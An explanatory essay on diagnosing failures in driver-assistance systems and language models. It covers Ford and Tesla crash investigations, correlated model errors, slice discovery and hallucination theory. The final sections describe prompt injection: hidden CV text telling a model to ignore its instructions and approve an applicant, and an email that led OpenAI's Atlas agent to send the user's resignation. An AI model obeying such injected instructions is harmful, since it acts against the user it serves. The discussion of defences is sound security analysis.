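The comparison with eyes is weak here, because people also crash in fog and a car doesn't have to share their limits. The point about noise is better, because radar measures speed well but is often poor at judging an object's shape or height, and a parked truck, a road sign and a bridge all approach a moving car at the same speed. If the software brakes for every strong reflection, the car will stop for bridges, but if it ignores stationary reflections, the car may hit the truck.

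Ford had to make this choice for BlueCruise, a system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examined two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night. In San Antonio, one Mach-E hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, another hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph and killed both drivers. Neither Mach-E braked or steered away before impact.

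Each car had five radars and a forward-facing camera. The NTSB's description of the sensors does not list lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Ford had designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow for a vehicle the sensors had never detected moving, because Ford was worried about false alarms from signs, overpasses and bridge supports. Both cars were going faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual did not mention this limit.

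Automatic emergency braking was a separate function that could act at higher speeds, but only if it detected a hazard with high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that level of confidence in conditions like these.

So radar does not guarantee that a car will brake for a stopped vehicle. Adding radar to a Tesla would not be enough either, because the software also needs a rule for what to do when radar detects something the camera cannot. Ford's emergency braking relied on both camera and radar, so it might not brake in dense fog even if the radar worked. Its collision warning could respond to radar alone, but only for moving objects.

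The Ford crashes are still weak evidence against radar in fog. Both happened in the dark and involved stationary vehicles, whereas NHTSA's published summaries don't give the speeds of the vehicles that FSD missed. If those vehicles were moving slowly, radar would have had a better chance of detecting them. Two crashes without mileage figures also can't show which company's cars hit stopped vehicles more often.

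The NTSB attributed both crashes mainly to the drivers, one distracted and the other distracted and drunk. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it criticized Ford for letting the driver set a speed far above the limit in a work zone. It recommended that Ford improve driver monitoring, keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is active and restrict speeding. Ford could make most of these changes with the same radars and forward camera.

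Braking may improve anyway because, as the NTSB noted, a recent federal standard covers crashes like these two. The standard is probably the automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule that NHTSA has since delayed. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) addresses that delay.

Other systems have trouble with stopped vehicles too. NHTSA is investigating openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, over five crashes into stopped vehicles, in which three people died and 11 were injured (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Robotaxis with lidar have also driven into emergency scenes. An investigator who attributes such a crash to cameras alone has to explain why systems with other sensors have similar-looking crashes.

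Tesla could provide a much better comparison than any of these. According to Jalopnik, it used a software update to switch off radar in older cars that already had it. The company may have camera and radar recordings of the same foggy roads from before the change. Its engineers could replay them with and without the radar data and count how often each version detects the vehicle ahead in time to stop. They would also have to count needless braking, because the version with radar could otherwise score better just by braking for everything.

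### Fewer false alarms

In 2022, NHTSA opened another investigation of Tesla after receiving 354 complaints of unexpected braking. It covered about 416,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars, many of them built without radar. Some critics blamed the removal of radar. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026, after complaints had fallen following software updates.

This is a reason not to blame hardware too soon. If cameras alone had made frequent needless braking unavoidable, software updates would not have reduced it. The decline is imperfect evidence, since owners may get used to a fault or tire of reporting it. But if the updates caused most of the decline, the fault was largely in the software.

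Tesla's update could have done this by making the software better at telling real obstacles from shadows, which would be a clear improvement. Or it could have raised the cut-off for braking, but then the car would fail to brake for more real hazards.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 harmless shadows and 10 real obstacles in poor visibility. With a low cut-off for braking, it brakes for 50 of the shadows and all 10 obstacles. With a higher one, it brakes for five shadows and eight obstacles. Complaints about needless braking could fall by 90%, but investigators looking only into unexpected braking would not see that the car now misses two obstacles.

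NHTSA seems to have this possibility in mind. In the FSD request, it asked for every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, along with any increase in missed detections. If Tesla accepted more missed detections in exchange for less false braking, reducing the problem in one investigation might have contributed to the problem in the other. NHTSA has published nothing showing that Tesla did this.

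The trade-off also gives a fairer way to judge the choice of sensors. If no cut-off keeps both kinds of error acceptably low, engineers need a better model or more information from sensors. Camera-only driving would deserve the blame if better models kept failing to keep both errors low with cameras alone but succeeded in the same tests with radar.

### The case for end-to-end learning

Engineers traditionally split driving software into separate modules that identify objects, predict their movements and plan the car's path. In an end-to-end system, they instead train a single network to turn camera images or other sensor data into a path or into steering and braking, often by having it imitate recordings of human drivers. According to Tesla's release notes for FSD version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a single end-to-end network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written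 code for driving on city streets.

Developers have a good argument for end-to-end learning. Modules pass each other summaries, which leave out information. If the first module outputs only "pedestrian, 30 meters", the planner cannot use the fact that the pedestrian is looking at a phone. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia similarly argued that training all the parts together would serve the whole task better than having people choose intermediate goals, such as finding lane markings. Their network learned to steer on several kinds of road from less than a hundred hours of driving.

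Learning from data also seems to suit a long tail of rare events, since no team can write a rule for each one. Tesla went further in a post that NHTSA quoted, writing that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

The first half of that argument is stronger than it may look. At that pace, the fleet covers about 206 million miles a day, so it would encounter a once-in-10-billion-miles event about every seven weeks. But Tesla has to notice the event among all those miles, save the recording and train on it successfully. One example every seven weeks may not improve the network much, and the fleet will not have encountered some events at all.

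Measurements from 2025 support part of the developers' case. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo trained models of increasing size on 500,000 hours of driving. As the researchers used more computing power, the models got steadily better at predicting and planning motion, including when driving in simulation. This suggests that larger learned systems will keep improving on average. But the researchers did not test whether training removes a particular faulty behavior, and their models did not cover the whole task from camera to steering wheel.

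### Are bad habits harder to remove?

Koopman accepts that end-to-end learning makes sophisticated behavior easier to achieve with less engineering at the start. But if the system learns something bad, he thinks it can be hard to work out which training data will change it. He presents this as speculation about why retraining sometimes fails, and says the question isn't settled.

End-to-end learning could plausibly contribute to a crash. Suppose that in nearly all of a company's foggy recordings, human drivers slow down behind other cars that are also slowing down. A network trained to imitate them could learn to slow down for fog or for brake lights, because either habit would fit the recordings. If it learned to respond only to brake lights, it would keep its speed when alone on a foggy road.

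More recordings of the same kind would not help, because they contain the same coincidence. The engineers would need recordings of drives in fog with no car ahead, but they wouldn't know that until they discovered what the network had learned. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a network sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake when the light is on, which is useless when the network itself has to decide when to brake. They found that, for this reason, giving a network more information can make it perform worse.

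A modular system can make the same mistake if engineers train its planner by imitation, but they may find the mistake sooner. In Tempe, investigators could see how Uber's software had classified Herzberg at each moment, which helped them find where the processing failed. A pure end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such labels. Some developers train theirs to output labels as well, which helps, though the network may not use them when it chooses a path.

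Koopman cites Waymo's school-bus exercise in Austin as an example of failed retraining, but it gives his conjecture little support. Waymo attributed the fault that led to the recall to a conflict between new software and an older feature. In the best-documented later incident, a remote assistant gave the car a wrong answer. Neither explanation requires end-to-end learning, and the first kind of failure can occur when separate parts of a system are incompatible.

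A fair test would compare an end-to-end system with a modular one that has the same sensors, training data and known fault. Researchers would give both the same corrective examples, then measure how often the fault returned in new variations of the scene. They would also have to check for new failures in ordinary scenes.

That check can reverse the result. Suppose one in every 100,000 scenes is of a certain type, and a fault affects 60% of those, causing six failures per million scenes. Retraining cuts the 60% to 5%, or half a failure per million. If it also causes one new failure in every 100,000 ordinary scenes, the total rises to about 10.5 per million, and the car fails more often than it did before the retraining. Software engineers call such new failures regressions. NHTSA has asked Tesla how it defines "regression", a term that appears often in the company's internal documents about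 performance.

Tesla's records may also help separate the effects of end-to-end learning from those of the sensors. The fatal FSD crash happened in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so it probably involved the older, more modular software. NHTSA has asked for the software version in each crash. If FSD missed vehicles in dust about as often before and after version 12, under similar conditions, end-to-end learning is unlikely to be the main cause, and the cameras or the degradation detector are likelier causes. If the rate rose sharply with the new network while the cameras stayed the same, investigators should look at the network first.

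## Do other models make the same mistake?

Comparing Tesla's crashes before and after version 12 has limits, because traffic, weather and drivers may have changed along with the software. Engineers who can run a model themselves can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. They can also repeat a failure hundreds of times without hurting anyone, which accident investigators can rarely do.

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check photographs of medicine trays. In one photograph, a tablet partly covers another, and the model counts seven tablets instead of eight. The hospital and the developer could run five experiments, each of which usually changes more than the last.

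| Experiment | If the miscount disappears | If it persists |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same photograph again | Random sampling decided the answer | The trained model favors the wrong answer |
| Change the photograph slightly | The trigger is narrow | The trigger is wider, perhaps any overlapping tablets |
| Retrain with another random seed | The cause lies in one trained model | The cause lies in the data, labels, training method or architecture |
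| Try another developer's model | The first developer probably chose something that caused it | The developers share a cause, or the "right" answer is wrong |
| Try another architecture | The architecture is a suspect | Shared data, wrong labels or a hard task are likelier causes |

The experiments cover most of the levels of cause described earlier, but not how a company is run. When the mistake disappears in an experiment near the bottom of the table, the result is harder to interpret, because another developer's model differs in data, size, training method and seed all at once.

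### Asking the same question again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) ran the first two experiments on 18 recent language models. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and asked each model every question six times. The questions form 136 families of four, and those in a family differ in names, wording or layout but require the same skill.

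The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each. Across all 18 models, about half of this shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes, though the best and worst models failed in very different ways.

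| Four tries at the same question | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 97.5% | 52.6% |
| Some right, some wrong | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| All wrong | 2.1% | 16.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra gave 16 right answers in a row for 92% of the families. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have done so for only 70% (0.978 to the power 16). The rate was higher because nearly all its errors came from about 11 questions that it failed almost every time, so asking one of those questions again would not help.

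Different models tended to fail on the same question, though changing the question slightly often removed the failure. Among the 12 best models, a model that failed anywhere in a family of four similar questions usually failed on just one and got the other three right on every run. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers out of 108. The other three versions together produced only 11 wrong answers.

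Kelly and colleagues concluded that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, since the models solved at least one question in nearly every family. This is a generous test of ability, because a model that counts the tablets correctly in three trays may still have no reliable way to separate the overlapping ones in the fourth. The error rates also don't apply to everyday questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in a trial group had failed.

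### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent and how much is scattered. They split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, its mean squared error is 1 − p. Bias contributes (1 − p)² of this and variance contributes p(1 − p), so variance makes up a share p of the error. The error is therefore all bias for a model that always fails, and 98% variance for one that passes 98% of the time.

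That is the case for the chatbot that gives a dangerous answer one time in 50. The high share of variance affects which repairs will work, though it doesn't excuse the developer. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, as Hägele and colleagues confirmed with 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini on a science test. If the hospital took the most common of nine counts, it would almost eliminate a miscount that happens one time in 50, but this wouldn't help if the model always counted seven.

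In experiments on models from 2025, errors became more scattered the longer a model reasoned or acted, even when the longer and shorter attempts were at the same question. In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as scattered as those of smaller models, or more so, though this trend was noisy. The result for easy questions fits GPT-6.2 Astra's record, since almost all of its remaining errors on easy questions were consistent.

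Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI systems on complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But their tasks had clear right answers, and they warn that bias, or consistent error, could dominate if developers train a model toward the wrong target. They also sampled repeatedly from fixed models, so their results cannot show whether a consistent error would survive retraining.

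### Retraining with another seed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random number generator. In training, it can determine the model's initial values and the order of the examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that a model's behavior can depend heavily on this arbitrary choice. They called a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary tests but may behave differently elsewhere.

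In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50, each with a different random seed. On ordinary photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

The seed therefore mattered about 24 times as much on pixelated images, and ordinary tests gave little warning of which models would do worst. But the average loss of 56 points was far larger than the differences between the models. All the models did poorly on pixelated images, so the main cause must lie in the data, training method or architecture.

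They found similar variation in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, from scratch with five random seeds, then adapted each version to a sentence-similarity task 20 times, using different seeds. The resulting 100 models had similar accuracy, but the correlation between their gender associations for various professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Two developers using the same data and code could therefore have released models that relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

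Other failures should persist when the model is retrained with a different random seed. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer model that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had used it to mark suspicious spots before photographing them. Any model that learned to score as well as possible on those photographs would use the ink. The developer would have to change the data or the training objective to remove the failure.

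If the tablet miscount disappears after retraining, the engineers have located the cause but may not have a lasting repair. The new model could fail on a different tray, because which trays a model fails on still depends on chance during training. If ten out of ten retrained models repeat the miscount, the engineers can be 95% confident that at least 74% of such training runs would produce it (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

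### How often would two models agree by chance?

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial model, but they can give the same photographs to a competitor's. To judge whether two models share more failures than chance would produce, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure called error consistency, or κ (kappa):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

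Two models agree on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). A κ of zero means they agree as often as this, and a κ of one means they always fail on the same inputs.

Two models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time by chance. If they agree 94% of the time instead, κ is 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. Both models then fail on 70 of every 1,000 photographs, compared with 10 if their errors were independent. A hospital that used the second model to check the first would catch only 30 of the first model's 100 errors, when it might have expected to catch 90.

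The correction for chance matters most when models are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 visual tasks that people solved 96% of the time. GPT-5.5 solved nine and Claude Fable 5 solved three. Two models with those scores would agree on about 87% of the tasks even if their errors were independent, because both fail almost all of them. The sets of tasks that the six models solved overlapped only weakly.

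Error consistency also treats two different wrong answers as agreement. If one model counts seven tablets and another counts nine, they may have failed for different reasons. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a version for multiple-choice questions. For each question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the products, which gives the probability that both models would choose the same option. They then average this probability across questions and correct it for chance in the same way.

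They used this measure on 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so difficulty is unlikely to explain most of the trend.

### How much do language models' errors overlap?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often the two models in a pair gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

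| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

The expected figures are probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong options, which attract 60%, 30% and 10% of wrong answers. If two models err independently, they will choose the same wrong option 46% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if all three were equally tempting. So part of the agreement could come from well-designed trick answers rather than a shared flaw.

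Trick answers alone don't easily explain why some pairs of models agree more than others. In the Hugging Face data, models from the same company agreed about 7 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture about 8 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for both factors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

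Overlapping errors reduce the value of a second opinion. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. If every pair of N answers has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent answers. Thirty answers are therefore worth about 1.65. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the researchers could not detect a higher correlation between models of the same family.

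Forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

### Shared data, shared architecture or a wrong answer key?

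If every model counts seven tablets, there may really be seven, and the answer key may be wrong. Errors in the key can make accurate models look as if they share a flaw. Suppose two models each answer 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly and make mistakes independently. If the key is wrong for 5% of the questions, κ will be nearly 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, the key will mark both models wrong on about 50, and on about 45 of those both will have answered correctly.

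Questions chosen because models fail them are especially likely to be faulty. Kelly and colleagues checked that people could solve their questions, but still had to discard 115 of 251 question families because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar problems. In a later audit of the final test, only 3% of the answers marked wrong looked possibly correct or defensible, so the shared failures that remain are mostly real mistakes.

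The way researchers run a test can also create a pattern in the errors. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), Ali looked for groups of questions that a model tends to get right or wrong together. Within a single model, these groups appeared only when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or the same worked examples. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model. Researchers can check for a letter preference by changing the order of the options.

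Once engineers have ruled out these explanations, they still have to separate the effects of data from those of architecture. Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers and found the highest error consistency, 0.79, between one with 18 layers and one with 121. Although the number and arrangement of their layers differed, both were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, and both were trained on the same collection of images, ImageNet. Their shared errors could come from the training data or from the convolutional design.

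A crossed experiment could show whether the data or the architecture causes the miscount. Engineers would train two architectures on each of two datasets and repeat each run with several seeds. If the miscount appears in both architectures with one dataset and in neither with the other, the data are the cause. If it appears in one architecture with both datasets and never in the other architecture, the architecture is the cause, and more data of the same kind will probably not fix it. If it appears in only one combination, both contribute.

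For commercial language models, outsiders must rely on weaker evidence. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four of them made similar errors about the world's writing systems, and treated this as its strongest evidence of a bias in their shared training text. The paper acknowledges some circularity in its method, and a biased set of reference answers could produce the same pattern. In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that switching from the usual transformer design to an alternative called Mamba may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

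Vision is a good candidate for a shared weakness. Kelly and colleagues attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. That share is high partly because 58% of their questions included a picture. Better evidence comes from their test of Gemini 4 Carbon with reduced reasoning effort. Its score for getting whole families right fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only three on vision. Many of its visual errors therefore probably arise in how it represents the picture, before it starts to reason.

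But other developers' models do much better. GPT-6.2 Astra got 90% of the vision families entirely right, compared with 62% for Claude Fable 5.2, so most of these errors are avoidable in a language model that accepts pictures. Even if every existing model failed, that wouldn't prove the failure was unavoidable. Proving that would take a mathematical argument like those researchers have made about hallucination (confident false statements).

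### Searching for failures that belong together

All these experiments start from a known failure. Slice discovery instead searches a model's errors for groups of similar inputs, called slices, on which the model does unusually badly. For example, some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on seeing a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. These models often miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who may still need treatment.

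Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, presented an algorithm that looks for such groups in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A separate model, trained on pictures with captions, converts each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures with similar content get similar numbers, and so do phrases that describe them.
2. **Slice.** A clustering algorithm groups pictures that have similar numbers, the same correct label and the same prediction from the model under test. Missed collapsed lungs without a drain should therefore end up together.
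3. **Describe.** The algorithm averages the numbers in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase that best matches what is left, such as "no chest drain".

Researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases, each with a known slice, or group of examples, that had a high error rate. Some slices were rare in the training data, some lacked a feature that usually accompanied the right answer, and some had many wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Because it missed nearly two-thirds, a search that finds no slice is weak evidence that a model's errors are isolated. The right repair also depends on the cause, because extra examples will help when a slice is rare but not when the new examples are mislabeled too.

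Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether these groups help people understand a model. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. The researchers then checked each description on a larger sample of photographs that matched it. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

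| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice-discovery algorithm | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted most of the photographs in a group were no more likely to be correct, probably because the algorithms look for errors. If a detector misses 10% of skis everywhere, an algorithm can still collect 20 missed pairs in deep snow, and a person will reasonably but wrongly blame the snow. The students also disagreed. All three who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the algorithms' groups.

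Researchers have since adapted the idea to language models. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person confirm whether selected errors follow the same pattern. They tested this on toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one ethnic group. For several slices, the method worked well after people labeled only 2% to 10% of the examples. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another.

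*CB-SLICE* (2026) criticizes Domino and similar methods for describing errors with an outside model, because the descriptions may not reflect how the failing model works. It instead uses models that make decisions through named concepts, and describes their errors with those same concepts. These descriptions could be more faithful, but a hospital with an ordinary language model would have to replace that model to use the method.

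The hospital should test any description of a failure on new photographs before ordering a repair, whichever method suggested it. An algorithm might, for example, link the miscounts to overlapping tablets. If the model then miscounts 12 of 100 new trays with overlapping tablets and two of 100 without, the engineers have probably found a real failure class. If it miscounts three with overlapping tablets and two without, they may only have described the photographs that the algorithm picked out.

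## Are some failures of language models built in?

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that certain failures of language models are unavoidable, and security experts make similar claims less formally. Developers might welcome these claims, since it is unfair to blame a company for failing to do the impossible. But a failure that is unavoidable for a program that has to answer every question may be easy to avoid for one that can decline, so we need to ask which systems each claim applies to.

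### A proof about every possible model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no developer can eliminate hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes any text and always finishes with an output. A second computable function, f, gives the only correct answer to each question. They say a model hallucinates if it disagrees with f on at least one question, however many of f's answers it has trained on.

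Their proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique the mathematician Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century. We list all the models down the side of a table and all possible questions along the top. Each stage of a model's training counts as a separate entry. We then choose f so that its answer differs from the first model's on the first question, from the second model's on the second question, and so on.

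| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Correct answer (f) | No | No | Yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong about at least one question. In a slightly stronger version of the argument, each model is wrong about infinitely many. The proof doesn't depend on the models' architecture, training data or instructions.

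The theorem's weak point is that it defines the correct answers, f, so that they contradict the answers models give. The maximum safe dose of a medicine does not depend on a chatbot's answer. The theorem therefore shows that no model could be right under every possible definition of the correct answers, but a model could still be right about every real medicine.

A language model can be wrong about infinitely many questions and still have a tiny error rate. There are infinitely many square numbers, but they make up only 0.1% of the first million whole numbers. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this kind of reply to the impossibility argument in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*.

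Xu and colleagues also give examples of real tasks that existing models cannot do. One is to list every string of n letters that uses only "a" and "b". There are 2^n such strings, so for n = 50 the list has more than a quadrillion entries. A model can't write out that list, but it could reply that the list is too long.

They acknowledge that their argument does not cover hallucinations about problems that a model has enough computing power to solve, which would include most questions about doses. It also does not apply when a model can consult an outside source of knowledge, such as a database. They prove a limit on answering every possible question from training examples alone. Every model has this limit, so the limit cannot explain why one chatbot gives more wrong doses than another.

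### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, estimated how often a model can be expected to hallucinate. Their main theorem concerns base models, which have learned to imitate a huge collection of text (pretraining) but have not yet been adjusted for use as assistants (post-training).

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

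Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues estimated how much a model has not seen by using the Good-Turing method, which relies on the share of items that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

More precisely, with a probability of at least 99%,

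error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, N is the number of statements, and m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). With s = 20% and 100 million statements, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. With a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8% minus δ, because the theorem has to allow more for chance.

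The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing how often statements to which the model gives a high probability appear in real text and in the model's output. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could imitate the text better by raising or lowering those probabilities. A model can avoid the bound only if δ is large, in which case it imitates its training text less closely.

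This result extends an earlier bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which did not account for questions or "I don't know" answers. The newer bound holds for any algorithm that learns from the same statements, so changing the architecture would not avoid it. But the bound covers only arbitrary facts. A model might partly infer a medicine's dose from similar medicines, so we cannot tell from the birthday calculation how often it will get doses wrong.

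Some hallucinations occur simply because a particular model is bad at the task. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one. Since the same developer had a model that could count the letters, this failure was not inherent in language models.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

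Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A developer could avoid them with a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". Such a program would be much less useful than a chatbot, but it shows that a system can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that finished chatbots keep guessing because of how developers grade them. Suppose two models each know the answers to 80 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 20, while the other guesses and gets five right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the model that guesses scores 85 and the one that abstains scores 80. Nine of the ten popular tests that the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

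They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. The guesser's score then falls to −50, while the model that abstained still has 80.

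On this account, the main cause is the objective, meaning what developers train and grade their models to do, rather than the architecture. The hallucinations are still a design failure, because every copy of the model has learned to guess, but the developer chose the objective and can change it. A company that does so alone may drop in the rankings, so Kalai and colleagues want the most influential tests to change.

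"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that guessing gives the best score under the usual grading, but does not measure how much less models would hallucinate under different grading. A medical chatbot that abstains may also leave someone who asks about an uncommon medicine without an answer. Letting the chatbot search should help, but if the search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

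### Instructions hidden in documents

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, and the model follows them. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gave the example of recruiters who use a model to score job applications. An applicant could add hidden text to a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the applicant for interview.

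David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. David C called language models "inherently confusable" and thought developers might never fully prevent prompt injection.

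Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described the problem as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like online scams. Atlas is a web browser with an AI agent that can click, type and send email for the user. OpenAI had trained another model to attack the agent, using a simulator to test and improve each attack. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent read a malicious email in the inbox and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

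The single-channel argument explains why developers cannot guarantee that a model will ignore hidden instructions, but not how often the model will follow them. Unlike Xu and colleagues' theorem, it is not a proof. Separate channels might not solve the problem. If an email says that a meeting has moved to three o'clock, a good assistant should change the calendar. It has to let the email affect what it does without letting the sender take control, and even people can find that distinction hard to make.

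The problem remained unsolved in late 2026. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that its GPT-6 Sol model scored 99.99% for resisting direct attacks but 97.13% for indirect ones, which come through outside content. If 2.87% of indirect attacks succeed and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 24 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

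Training on more attacks can leave agents easier to hijack, according to research reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026). A collection of thousands of successful attacks may mostly repeat the same one, so its size is a poor measure of how many types of failure the developer has found. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, December 2026), the head of a company that sells AI agent software said no vendor could honestly promise to catch every prompt injection.

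### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Developers can instead assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. David C recommends conventional software controls that restrict what the system can do, whatever the model produces. He cites a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level.

Under this rule, the email agent would lose its permission to send messages once it had read an email from a stranger. The malicious email might still make the agent draft a resignation letter, but the agent could not send it. But the user would also have to approve ordinary replies. According to The Record, one proposed solution's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

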